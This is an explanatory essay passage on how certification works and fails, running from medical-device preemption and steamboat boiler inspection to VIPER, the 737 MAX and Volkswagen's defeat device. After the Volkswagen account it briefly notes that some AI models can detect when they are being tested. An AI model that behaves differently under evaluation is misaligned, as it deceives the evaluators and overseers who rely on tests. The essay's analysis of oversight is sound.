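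Charles Riegel was injured in 1996, when a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in his coronary artery. This time the device had premarket approval. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the Court ruled for Medtronic. The FDA had examined the catheter for safety and required the company to make it almost exactly as described in the application, so a state-law duty to make a different catheter would conflict with a federal requirement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.*, the vote was 8 to 1, and the ruling bars claims about design, testing, labelling and manufacturing, among others, to the extent that they go beyond the federal requirements.

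Under the ruling, a patient can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's rules and state law provides damages for the violation, because the state duty then parallels the federal one. Justice Ginsburg wrote in dissent that the Court had not decided what happens when evidence of a defect emerges only after approval.

Riegel's doctor used the catheter in a type of artery the label warned against, and inflated it to ten atmospheres when the label's limit was eight. The case is therefore not a clear example of a bad approval. The ruling prevented a jury from deciding the claim, though a jury might have rejected it.

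### Should approval settle the matter?

Justice Scalia, writing for the majority in *Riegel*, argued that juries see the harm a device does but not its benefits. Suppose an approved catheter saves 100 of every 1,000 patients and kills 5, while a gentler design would save 80 and kill 2. The approved design saves more lives on balance, 95 against 78. But only the families of those it killed are in court, so a jury might well find the design defective. The FDA's experts have to consider the patients it saved as well. Scalia also borrowed Justice Breyer's point in *Lohr* that it would be strange for Congress to stop state legislatures and agencies from setting their own device standards but leave a single jury free to do so.

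The argument is serious but somewhat unfair to juries. Many states already have juries weigh a design's risks against its benefits, and a manufacturer can call experts to describe the patients who were saved. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result because of the statute's wording, objected that nothing in its history suggested Congress had been worried about juries. Scalia replied that the Court did not rest its decision on Congress's motives.

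Ginsburg's main objection was that patients go uncompensated when the review fails. Someone injured by a badly designed but approved device can no longer recover damages if the maker followed the rules, and the Act provides no federal compensation instead. The FDA can order a recall, but a recall does not pay for the patient's further treatment. She quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who wrote that even the most thorough review may miss problems and that lawsuits gave patients separate protection. By 2008 the FDA had changed its position and supported Medtronic.

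The two sides drew different lessons from the Dalkon Shield. The majority noted that many people thought the thousands of lawsuits over it showed that courts could not manage the risks of such devices. Ginsburg pointed out that Congress knew about hundreds of those lawsuits when it passed the Act and gave no sign of wanting to stop them.

Courts can take an approval into account without either ignoring it or treating it as conclusive. Ginsburg explained in her dissent that most states let a jury count compliance with regulations as one factor in the manufacturer's favour. Medtronic could then have presented the FDA's approval as evidence that it had taken due care, and Riegel could have tried to show that the FDA was wrong. This seems to fit the evidence better than either extreme. A review of 1,200 hours is good evidence about a device, but the majority did not estimate how often such reviews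 lead the FDA to approve devices it should reject, and the hours alone are not enough to work that out. Lawsuits can also bring out internal documents that an agency has never seen, which helps to correct its mistakes. But manufacturers would have less certainty, and some might then not develop useful devices. It is hard to say how large that effect would be.

The legal force of an official statement is a rather poor guide to how much checking lies behind it. The deeper review carried more weight in court in *Riegel* than the shallower one did in *Lohr*, but this does not hold as a general rule. Ginsburg observed that the FDA's review of new drugs is at least as rigorous as premarket approval, yet courts had overwhelmingly allowed patients to sue over approved drugs. In 2009 the Supreme Court let a patient's claim over a drug's label stand in *Wyeth v. Levine*. Unlike the drug law, the device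 law contains a clause that overrides state requirements. Similarly, a patent gets a strong presumption of validity after about eighteen hours of examination because Congress attached one to it.

### Borrowed authority

Sellers have a reason to blur these differences. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American demand for Chinese-made masks, gloves and tests rose sharply, and so did the number of companies registering with the FDA. Shaw-Dore, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) report in *China Office Sees Increase in Use of Misleading Medical Device Registration "Certificates"* that some of these companies showed buyers an "FDA registration certificate", in some cases with the FDA's logo on it. The FDA does not issue such certificates for devices. Some came from agents hired to fill in the online registration form, who supplied them as a kind of receipt. Shaw-Dore and colleagues, who are FDA officials,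 think some companies may not have understood what registration meant. In March 2021 the agency wrote to 25 firms, 16 in China and the rest in the United States, asking them to stop producing the certificates.

These certificates give a false signal, as the word "patented" does on a skin cream, but here the law addresses the problem directly. A company commits illegal misbranding if it implies that registration means official approval. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* applies the same rule to cleared devices. *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022), by the law firm Goodwin, describes warning letters that the FDA sent over both kinds of claim and advises companies to review all the language on their websites and marketing materials. France used to make patent owners print a disclaimer, whereas the FDA forbids the misleading claim. A company may still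 truthfully write "FDA cleared", but many customers probably do not know that this differs from "FDA approved".

Private seals raise the same problem. The Federal Trade Commission, which stopped the Vacudex advertisements, addresses them in *Certifications and seals of approval* (16 CFR 260.6), part of its guidance on environmental marketing. The guidance is not binding in itself, so the Commission still has to prove that a particular advertisement is deceptive, but most of the reasoning would apply equally to a safety seal.

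A seal must not suggest more independence than the certifier has. In one of the Commission's examples, a paint manufacturer awards its own product a "GreenLogo", which deceives buyers unless the manufacturer clearly discloses that it awarded the seal itself. In another, a competent certifier awards a "Certified Non-Toxic" seal. Most of the certifier's board members come from outside the industry, but the seal is still deceptive because industry members can veto changes to the standard. But a seller need not disclose that it paid the certifier a reasonable fee, because the Commission assumes that consumers expect this.

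The seal also must not suggest that the certifier checked more than it did. If "EarthSmart" tested a product only for chemical emissions, an EarthSmart logo alone is likely to make buyers think the product is good for the environment in general. The seller can fix this by stating next to the logo what the certifier tested. Even an evaluation of 35 environmental attributes does not justify a seal that reads only "Environment Approved".

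A seller with a third-party certificate must still have evidence for its claims, including everything that buyers would reasonably take the seal to mean, which may be more than the certifier tested. The maker of a cleaning fluid with a "non-toxic" seal would need evidence that the fluid is non-toxic. It could not defend itself merely by producing the certificate, just as the sellers of Vacudex could not defend themselves merely by producing their patent. But the Commission usually asks for evidence only after the advertisement has appeared, and only if something has made it suspicious.

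## When has certification earned its credibility?

Buyers rarely learn how often a certifier is wrong. Steamboat inspection in nineteenth-century America is a partial exception, because a bad boiler that had passed inspection could explode in front of a crowd. The *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing about 150 people by one count and closer to 200 by another. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* reports that 185 boats exploded on the western rivers and 45 in the rest of the country in the three decades after 1816. People knew that boilers could explode, but passengers could not judge whether the one on their own boat was safe.

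### Why boilers burst

Engineers could not judge a boiler's safety very well either. Some believed that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. Others thought that water pumped into a hot boiler flashed into high-pressure steam. In 1830 the US Treasury agreed to pay the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, about $1,500 to test such ideas. The Institute built a small glass boiler so that its investigators could watch the water. It also burst other boilers in a quarry outside the city.

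Both theories turned out to be wrong. Adding water to a hot boiler lowered the pressure, and a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler as violently as a sudden one. The investigators also found that metal weakened when water no longer covered it, which helps explain why most explosions happened at or near docks. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, point out that the boat's main shaft drove the pump that fed the boiler. When the boat stopped, so did the pump, but the crew kept the fire going to save time, and the falling water left hot metal exposed.

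In 1836 the Institute sent Congress its findings and a draft law. The draft would have set a minimum thickness for boiler plate and required inspectors to test each boiler with water at three times its working pressure.

### A weak law and a stronger one

Congress left out almost all of this when it passed its first inspection law in 1838, after the *Moselle* explosion. *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008) describes how the law worked. A boat's owner asked a federal judge to name an inspector and paid that inspector $5 for the boiler and $5 for the hull. The inspector had to find the boiler "fit for use", a phrase the law did not define. Inspectors competed for the fees, and an owner whose boat crossed several districts could pick the most lenient inspector, so the false-pass rate must have been very high.

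Ten years later, Congress asked the Commissioner of Patents whether changes to patent law would help. He said they would not. Inventors had already patented more than 400 boiler safety devices, and he concluded that no device could reliably prevent explosions.

In 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a much longer law for passenger steamers. Inspectors now had to fill each boiler with cold water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the permitted limit, so a standard new high-pressure boiler limited to 110 pounds per square inch had to withstand 165. They also had to check that the pumps could feed the boiler whether or not the boat was moving, which dealt with the danger at docks. They recorded the test pressure and many other details in a certificate and swore that it was true.

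The law also put inspectors on a salary and sent the owners' fees to the Treasury. An inspector who refused to certify a boat had to give written reasons, and the owner could not get a repair order changed by going to another district. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots, and could suspend them. Nine supervising inspectors met at least once a year to revise the rules.

### What happened to the explosions

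In 1857 the government reported that accidents on the western rivers had killed 1,571 people in the five years before the law and 315 in the five years after it. Mashaw warns that the earlier figure came from newspapers, which almost certainly exaggerated. In the late 1850s, newspapers reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Even if we halve the earlier figure, deaths fell by about 60%.

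People were also travelling much more. Langlois and colleagues combined corrected accident lists with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers. The table below adds up their annual figures. A person-mile is one person travelling one mile.

| Period | Inspection law | Explosions | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
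| 1833–37 | None | 45 | 23 | 220 |
| 1838–42 | 1838 law | 44 | 12 | 148 |
| 1843–47 | 1838 law | 52 | 10 | 75 |
| 1848–52 | 1838 law | 69 | 8 | 106 |
| 1853–57 | 1852 law | 29 | 2.3 | 19 |
| 1858–60 (three years) | 1852 law | 18 | 2.2 | 42 |

The public noticed the rising number of explosions during the 1840s, but the risk per mile had fallen by almost two-thirds between the mid-1830s and about 1850, before the stronger law of 1852. Langlois and colleagues found no sign that the 1838 law contributed to this decline. In the five years after 1852, the explosion rate fell by about 70%. The explosion rate is a steadier measure than the death rate, which a few bad accidents can change a lot.

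The paper also projects the earlier trend forward to estimate the explosion rate without the 1852 law. The projected rate was more than four times the actual one in 1853, but only 1.7 times in 1860, so the law may partly have brought forward an improvement that was coming anyway. The paper is an unpublished first draft with 36 years of data, so the exact sizes are uncertain. It does include a useful check, in which treating the law as if it dated from 1848 or 1850 produced no significant effect.

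The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) gives a more favorable comparison, in which deaths fell over thirty years from one in 55,174 people carried to one in 1.7 million. But almost everything about steamboats could have changed in that time, so the decline may not be due to regulation alone.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Better engineering is the most serious rival explanation. In the years just before 1852, many boats acquired a "doctor pump", which could feed the boiler while the boat was stopped. Better water gauges and stronger boiler ends spread around the same time. Annual figures cannot cleanly separate the effects of these improvements from those of the law. But the law required a reliable water supply and steam gauges, so inspection probably helped spread some of the improvements.

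Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government may have done more good by paying for research and publishing it than by inspecting boats. The Franklin Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, but 10,000 copies of the Commissioner of Patents' report, which included long extracts from it, were printed in 1849. This could have helped, but knowledge spreading from one engineer to another would more likely produce a gradual decline than a sharp drop in 1853.

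Liability seems to have done little to reduce explosions. The 1838 law treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages. Prosecutors brought only 18 cases in the first ten years and won nine, and six of those nine defendants later had their penalties reduced or cancelled. Explosions still declined after Congress dropped the negligence rule in 1852 at the owners' request.

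Insurance pricing probably doesn't explain the steamboat case either. According to Mashaw, underwriters had stopped covering losses from boiler explosions by 1842, so premiums could do little to reward owners for safe boilers. In 1853 the supervising inspectors reported that insurers were much more willing to cover boats that had passed inspection. The inspectors had an interest in saying so, but if they were right, insurers were relying on the certificate.

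### Insurers as inspectors

On land, private insurers led the certification of boilers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, insured boilers that its own staff inspected. If an inspector passed a bad boiler and it exploded, the company had to pay for the damage.

Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written on the company's fiftieth anniversary, says that boiler insurers spent about half of their premiums on inspection. It warns that an insurer who tried to cut inspection spending heavily risked a proportionally larger rise in losses. In 1915 inspectors found 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous. Some of the boilers with dangerous defects would presumably have exploded without inspection, though the inspectors themselves decided which defects were dangerous.

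Reliable figures for explosions on land before and after Hartford are hard to find. Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*, published by the company's present owner, says American boilers exploded almost once every four days in the 1850s. By 1897 Hartford was counting about one explosion a day. Industry was using far more boilers by then, so the risk per boiler may well have fallen, but the counts alone are not enough to establish that.

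The British had started earlier, with private inspection from 1855 and insurance from 1859. Bartrip (1980), in *State and the Steamboiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, quotes a witness who complained to Parliament in 1870 that factory boilers were "left without any inspection whatever". Fitch believed that boilers still caused relatively fewer casualties in England than in America, though he admitted that the statistics were limited, and he blamed American haste. If he was right, private inspection can work well without a legal requirement. He also noted that American locomotive boilers, which were mostly uninsured, exploded often until federal rules seemed to reduce the number of explosions.

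An insurer cares about the losses it has to pay for, which may be much smaller than the total harm. Hartford's early policies covered property but not deaths or injuries, and for decades coverage was normally about $5,000 per boiler. In 1905, a boiler explosion and fire at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and did about $250,000 of damage.

Massachusetts introduced state boiler rules after the boiler explosion in Brockton. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) followed with the 1914 edition of its boiler code, which many states later made law. Munich Re's *If it were just insurance, it wouldn't be HSB* claims that Hartford Steam Boiler's standards had quickly become the specifications for boiler design. This is the company's own account, but engineers would plausibly have started from rules that inspectors had already used for decades.

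Fire insurers faced a similar problem with electricity. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began in Chicago in 1894, when William Merrill, who investigated electrical hazards for insurers, set up a small laboratory with money from associations of fire insurers. It first tested insulating material, then wires, switches and other equipment that could start a fire.

Suppose a new switch goes into 10,000 insured buildings and burns down one in 1,000 of them each year, at $20,000 a building. The insurers would lose $200,000 a year, far more than the cost of a test. They could charge more to cover a known danger, so they needed accurate results from UL. Every insurer could use those results, so it made sense to share the cost of testing. Manufacturers' fees later became UL's main income, so its early years are better evidence for a laboratory that insurers fund. In The Korea Times, James and Chase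 Malackowski, founders of an AI assurance company, cite UL as a precedent for independent audits of AI developers. Others have proposed that insurers do for AI what Hartford did for boilers.

### What made inspection reliable?

People could count the failures, which clearly helped. In 1856 the inspectors examined 1,122 steamers, and about three boats exploded on the western rivers. Even if the same number exploded elsewhere, the rate was roughly one in 190. No buyer of a credence good has a figure like this. But explosions were just as visible between 1838 and 1852, when inspection was close to useless, so visible failures can discredit a bad certificate without improving it. Feedback was probably weaker at UL, since a fire can destroy the evidence of what started it.

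Understanding why boilers exploded mattered less than one might expect. River engineers knew that low water often preceded an explosion long before they knew why, and a dependable link between a fault that inspectors can measure and the accident may be enough. France had adopted boiler rules in 1823 that Mashaw considers more sophisticated than the American law of 1852. The Institute's knowledge also did little for inspection during the sixteen years Congress ignored it, and Mashaw credits the later improvement mostly to how the 1852 law organised the inspectors.

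The water test put a boiler under more pressure than it would face in normal use. But it was done cold and once a year, so it could not reproduce the effects of overheated metal, a careless crew or rust that formed between tests. Congress had also set the test pressure at half of what the Institute recommended, apparently without any scientific reason. In April 1865 the steamer *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,800 people. Design World attributes the disaster partly to overloading and low water, which a yearly boiler test could not prevent. Hartford's inspectors examined 332 boilers in one early month but pressure-tested only 18, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*.

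Hartford and the fire insurers lost money if they passed something dangerous, whereas the steamboat inspectors earned the same salary whether or not a boat exploded. But from 1852, the inspectors no longer lost business by refusing a boat. It therefore seems more important that a certifier lose nothing by refusing than that it profit from being right. A salary does not make anyone diligent, though, and Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* soon complained that the New York inspectors were not enforcing the new law strictly.

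Certifiers also need to correct their own mistakes. By 1855, the Treasury had put the Evans safety guard on hundreds of steamboats. The guard used an alloy that melted at a set temperature to warn of an overheated boiler. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) reports that it apparently did not work well. The engineers who had to use it called it a humbug, and their resistance had ended its use by the early 1860s. They were also defending their independence, but they saw every day how the device behaved.

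The supervising inspectors also learned from accidents. Local inspectors investigated each one and reported the cause, and the supervisors changed the rules for boilers, life preservers and navigation. This mattered more as boilers became safer. Scientific American counted 474 steamboat deaths in 1860. Explosions caused 80 and collisions caused 308, and most of the collision deaths occurred in one accident on Lake Michigan.

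## How does certification fail when the technology is new or opaque?

Steamboat inspectors could test a boiler at a higher pressure than it would meet in normal use, and if it later exploded, the failure was obvious. Certifiers of microchips and software can seldom run such a conclusive test or count on failures being so visible. Nobody can test these products under every condition they will meet, and few people outside the company that built them understand how they work. A certificate can therefore mislead buyers even if the certifier followed every rule.

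### A proof with gaps in it

In 1986 a British government advisory council suggested that any computer system whose failure could kill more than ten people should eventually need a mathematical proof that its design was correct. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie explains in *Knowing Machines* that proof is attractive because a computer system has far too many combinations of inputs and internal states to test them all, and because installing three copies does not help if they share a design fault.

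A team at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, tried to prove that the design of a microprocessor called VIPER was correct. Kershaw (1987) wrote in *The VIPER Microprocessor* that computer control could in principle prevent many accidents, but that computers were not yet reliable enough to put in charge of human lives. VIPER was deliberately simple, and it stopped when it detected an error. RSRE's director called it "the first commercially available microprocessor with a proven correct design".

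The team described the chip at four levels. The top level was the specification, which defined what each instruction should do to the chip's memory and registers. The second level split each instruction into steps. The third was a model of the chip's main components, and the bottom level was the plan of individual logic gates. To prove the design correct, someone had to connect the specification to the gates by an unbroken chain of logical steps.

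NASA paid Computational Logic, a Texas firm, to check whether anyone had completed a formal verification of the VIPER microprocessor. Brock and Hunt (1991) concluded in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* that nobody had.

| Connection | Work done | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Specification to steps | A proof by hand, then a computer-checked proof with over a million inferences | The proof did not examine the chip's arithmetic |
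| Specification to components | A computer-checked account of what each instruction does at this level | Nobody proved that the results match the specification |
| Components to gates | More than 6,000 simulated test patterns | Nobody proved that the patterns cover every case |

The test patterns relied on a shortcut that RSRE called "intelligent exhaustion". If one input to an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so a single test covers two cases. This works well for much of a chip but badly for addition, where every digit can affect the result. RSRE therefore divided the 32-bit arithmetic unit into eight slices and tested one. Only ordinary engineering argument supported the claim that the slices would work together.

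The proof by hand had taken three weeks. Avra Cohn of Cambridge University then spent six months redoing it by computer and found mistakes in the description of the steps, which invalidated the earlier proof. One mistake was that the chip checked whether the previous instruction was legal instead of the one it had just fetched. The manufactured chips did not have this fault, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. That difference weakened the claim, since a proof about one description provides little assurance about a chip made from another.

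Even a complete proof of the VIPER chip's design would have guaranteed less than many buyers probably assumed. Cohn points out in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that logic can compare two descriptions but cannot establish that one captures what the designer wanted or that the other matches the physical chip. VIPER's specification left out what happens when an operator resets the chip or its memory fails to respond. It also did not define negative numbers, so nobody could have used it to prove that the chip correctly adds 5 and −3. Such limits appear in a proof as assumptions, and Cohn warned that advertisements tend to drop them.

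### How the VIPER case ended

RSRE had designed VIPER, so it was not strictly certifying the chip. But companies that sold VIPER products could cite the government laboratory's claims, and one of them, Charter Technologies, came to regret relying on them. Charter, a small English firm, bought licences to sell the software tools and other equipment that customers needed to use the chip. In a 1988 advertisement, its managing director, Digby Dyke, promised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification.

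Cohn reported in May 1988 that this kind of claim was misleading. The report went to RSRE, but Charter said it did not see the findings until mid-1989. *Computer Weekly* reported on this in July 1990, in an article that Windley (1990) passed on in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. By then Teknis, an Australian company, had spent eighteen months building a railway signalling system around VIPER and was threatening to sue. Marconi, which made prototype chips, was cutting back its commitment and complained that the ministry had cancelled a meeting about what it could guarantee.

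In January 1991 Charter sued the ministry for negligent misrepresentation, alleging that it had wasted its money because nobody had proved the design. The ministry denied this. According to an article from *The Independent* reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991), the ministry required Charter to put up £75,000 towards the ministry's legal costs in case Charter lost. Charter stopped trading on 2 May and dropped the case, so no court ruled on what counts as a proof. Dyke blamed the losses on VIPER and the ministry's refusal to renew unrelated contracts. MacKenzie adds that the chip was selling badly anyway, because it was too slow and simple for many uses and engineers preferred familiar chips whose bugs they already knew.

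In 1991, a defence minister told Parliament that there was "debate among theoreticians" about whether the VIPER microprocessor was proved, but that nobody had found an error in its design. He called it the best microprocessor available for safety-critical work and said that the ministry was not using it in any of its own safety-critical systems (Hansard, 1991).

The minister was probably right that RSRE had checked VIPER more thoroughly than other makers checked their chips. Brock and Hunt agreed that it had passed extensive simulation and informal checks, and they had little reason to overstate its quality because their firm was developing a rival verified chip. Learning of the gaps in the proof therefore gave a buyer no reason to think the chip dangerous. But Charter and Teknis thought they were getting a proof, which would have ruled out a whole class of faults, when they were getting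 a very carefully tested chip. Only a few specialists could tell the difference. One of VIPER's designers, John Cullyer, repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margin of a draft of the NASA review.

### A regulator with an old description

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airliners. In March 2017 it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, the latest version of an aircraft it had first certified fifty years earlier. A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

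The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some unusual manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. At first MCAS was meant to act only at high speed, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The new version relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

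The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. It authorised about 1,500 Boeing employees to check that the company's designs met the rules, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing the more powerful MCAS. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not, and neither did the officials who decided how much training pilots would need. Those officials had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

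The FAA also relied on Boeing's view of what would happen if MCAS failed. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds, so it did not classify such a failure as potentially catastrophic, and the system received less scrutiny. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and found the result catastrophic.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists two further themes of the investigation: pressure to compete with a new Airbus, and "conflicted representation" among Boeing employees who were supposed to act for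 the FAA. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its language is harsher than that of the other inquiries. Its most important point does not depend on politics, however, since Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. If they were right, an aircraft that met every requirement still crashed twice in five months.

The FAA had a reasonable defence of delegation. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Boeing's engineers also know the aircraft far better than an official who sees it for a few weeks, and the FAA would probably have to recruit many people from Boeing to match their expertise. An official advisory committee concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound. Its supporters could add that only two passengers had died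 in accidents on American airlines over the previous decade, although good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to that record.

This is a strong argument for letting the maker's engineers do the tests. It is a weaker argument for letting them decide which parts of the design deserve independent attention, because the regulator can't ask about a change it doesn't know about.

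Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and companies face penalties for pressuring them. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating work on critical new features. These rules directly address what went wrong with MCAS, but they will help less if the manufacturer does not realise that a feature is critical.

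### A car that recognised the test

A regulator that runs its own tests can still get the wrong answer if the product can detect the test. Before a car goes on sale in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify that it meets exhaust pollution limits. The standard test takes place in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The fixed pattern lets the agency compare cars, but manufacturers also know exactly what to expect.

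From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that checked for signs of an emissions test, including the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. During the test, a car on rollers speeds up and slows down without anyone turning the wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on when it detected a test and turned them down on the road, where the car emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs.

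The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, helped expose this without looking for fraud. It expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones and wanted figures to show European regulators. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them around California, taking one as far as Seattle. They published the results in May 2014.

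| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | Standard laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the legal limit | Passed |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Passed |
| BMW X5 | Generally within the limit, except on some hills | Passed |

Cars often pollute somewhat more on real roads than in a laboratory, but a factor of 35 was hard to explain, especially as the BMW stayed mostly within the limit. Volkswagen told the regulators that the cause was technical and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars in 2015 and found that they still polluted too much. The EPA and California then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels until it explained why. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software that American law calls a "defeat device". About 480,000 cars in the United States had it, and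 about 11 million worldwide.

Software that recognised the standard emissions test let cars pass almost every time they should have failed, and running the test more carefully or repeating it would not have helped. Regulators needed a test that the car could not recognise. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add road tests but did not say what they would be, and the European Union added a road test to its approval procedure. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested.

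The EPA had less excuse because it had already seen the same problem in trucks. In 1998 it reached a settlement worth about a billion dollars with makers of truck engines that polluted more on the road than in the official test. West Virginia University developed its portable testing equipment partly because of that settlement. The EPA went on to require road testing of trucks, but it continued to rely mainly on laboratory tests for cars.

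### Secure against whom?

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying computer security, is meant to prevent misunderstandings by putting the details of each certification in writing. A document called the security target states exactly which version of a product the certificate covers, which threats the product should resist and what the evaluators may assume about its surroundings. A laboratory evaluates the product against this document, and a national authority issues the certificate. More than thirty countries recognise one another's certificates, at least for the less demanding evaluations.

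The certificate includes an assurance level from 1 to 7, which grades how deeply the laboratory assessed the product rather than how secure the product is. A product with modest security aims can earn a high level if the laboratory examines it thoroughly.

Microsoft's Windows 2000 shows that a certificate can leave out what buyers want to know. In 2002 it received level 4, which was high for an ordinary commercial product. But the requirements it met assumed a well-managed organisation whose users were not hostile, and covered only accidental or casual attempts to get round the security. Most buyers were worried about attackers on the internet. The certificate also applied to a particular configuration, so installing a later security patch could make a computer safer but mean that it no longer matched the certified one.

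Unlike Windows buyers, people who paid by card in British shops could not look up the assumptions behind the certification. In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson, security researchers at Cambridge University, examined two widely used terminals for entering PINs. The makers had protected the secret keys inside with sensors that erased them if someone opened the case. But card details and PINs travelled along a connection that the sensors did not properly protect. On one terminal, a thief could reach this connection with a bent paperclip through a gap in the casing, record the data and copy the card's magnetic stripe. On the other, the thief needed to drill a small hole.

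Both terminals had passed an evaluation for Visa, and the British banks' trade association described them as evaluated under the Common Criteria. When the researchers asked for the evaluation reports, nobody would release them. The British authority responsible for Common Criteria certificates said it had never certified the terminals. A laboratory had evaluated them, but the results had not gone through the official scheme. The national authority is involved only when a product is "Common Criteria certified", and few shopkeepers would notice the difference between that and "Common Criteria evaluated".

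In *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012), Murdoch, Mike Bond and Anderson returned to the case and traced such schemes back to a 1970 report for the US Department of Defense. The customer in that report would use the computers itself and suffer if they were insecure. In card payments, the banks and manufacturers that arrange the evaluation are often not the customers and shops that lose money when it fails. The manufacturer also typically pays the laboratory. Someone who will bear the losses has more reason to ask whether the evaluators assumed that the attack that matters would not happen.

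A narrow certificate still has some value. An evaluator has to choose a specific configuration to examine, and a precise claim is easier to check than a promise of general security. But a buyer who reads only the scheme's name has to guess whether the certified product resembles the one on sale.

### When one failure casts doubt on other certificates

Buyers can learn something from an exposed failure about products that nobody has examined. Suppose a buyer thinks there is an 80% chance that a certifier is strict, with a false-pass rate of 0.20, and a 20% chance that it is lenient, with a rate of 0.80. In the earlier example with these rates, about 2.3% of the strict certifier's approved products were unsafe, compared with 8.6% of the lenient one's. The buyer should therefore expect about 3.5% of the products with this certifier's mark to be unsafe.

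Suppose an outsider now picks one of these products at random, takes it apart and finds that it is unsafe. That finding is nearly four times as likely if the certifier is lenient, so the chance that the certifier is lenient rises from 20% to about 48%. The expected share of unsafe products among the rest rises from 3.5% to 5.3%.

The random choice matters because even a strict certifier that has approved 10,000 products will almost certainly have passed some unsafe ones, so a news report that one of them has failed should hardly change the buyer's mind. The reason for the failure is often more informative. The gaps in VIPER's proof concerned one chip, but Volkswagen's software showed that the standard test could not catch any car programmed to recognise it, which cast doubt on every manufacturer's certificates that depended on that test. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation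 had already combined road tests of modern diesels from several manufacturers and found that their average emissions were about seven times the European limit. Some of those manufacturers had not used a defeat device and had simply designed their cars around an easy test.

Foreign regulators provide the best evidence that a failure can reduce trust in later certificates. Before the crashes, other countries generally accepted much of the FAA's work on American aircraft without repeating it. After the second crash, China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019 and the European Union did so the next day, while the FAA was still defending the aircraft. The FAA grounded it on 13 March. When the FAA cleared a modified MAX to fly again in November 2020, the European regulator carried out its own review and test flights before approving it two months later. The regulator's director told the European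 Parliament that it would also examine future American designs more closely, so the loss of trust in FAA certificates extended to aircraft that had nothing to do with MCAS.

Airlines were more forgiving. Some cancelled orders while the MAX was grounded, but Ryanair ordered 75 more within weeks after the FAA cleared it to fly again. Airlines may have reasoned that an aircraft several regulators had just examined closely was now safer than most. They also had few alternatives, because Airbus had a long waiting list.

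Car buyers also reacted to the Volkswagen scandal, though perhaps not to the failure of certification. The economist Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues estimated that the scandal cost other German carmakers billions of dollars in American sales. They compared German makes with non-German ones, all of which needed EPA certificates, so their estimate can reflect a loss of faith in German cars but not a loss of faith in the EPA that affected every make equally.

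The VIPER evidence is also ambiguous. Teknis and Marconi clearly lost confidence in what RSRE had told them, but the chip had never sold well. Confidence in formal proof itself survived. In April 1991, while Charter was failing, the Ministry of Defence issued a standard that favoured fully formal proof for its most critical software, according to MacKenzie.

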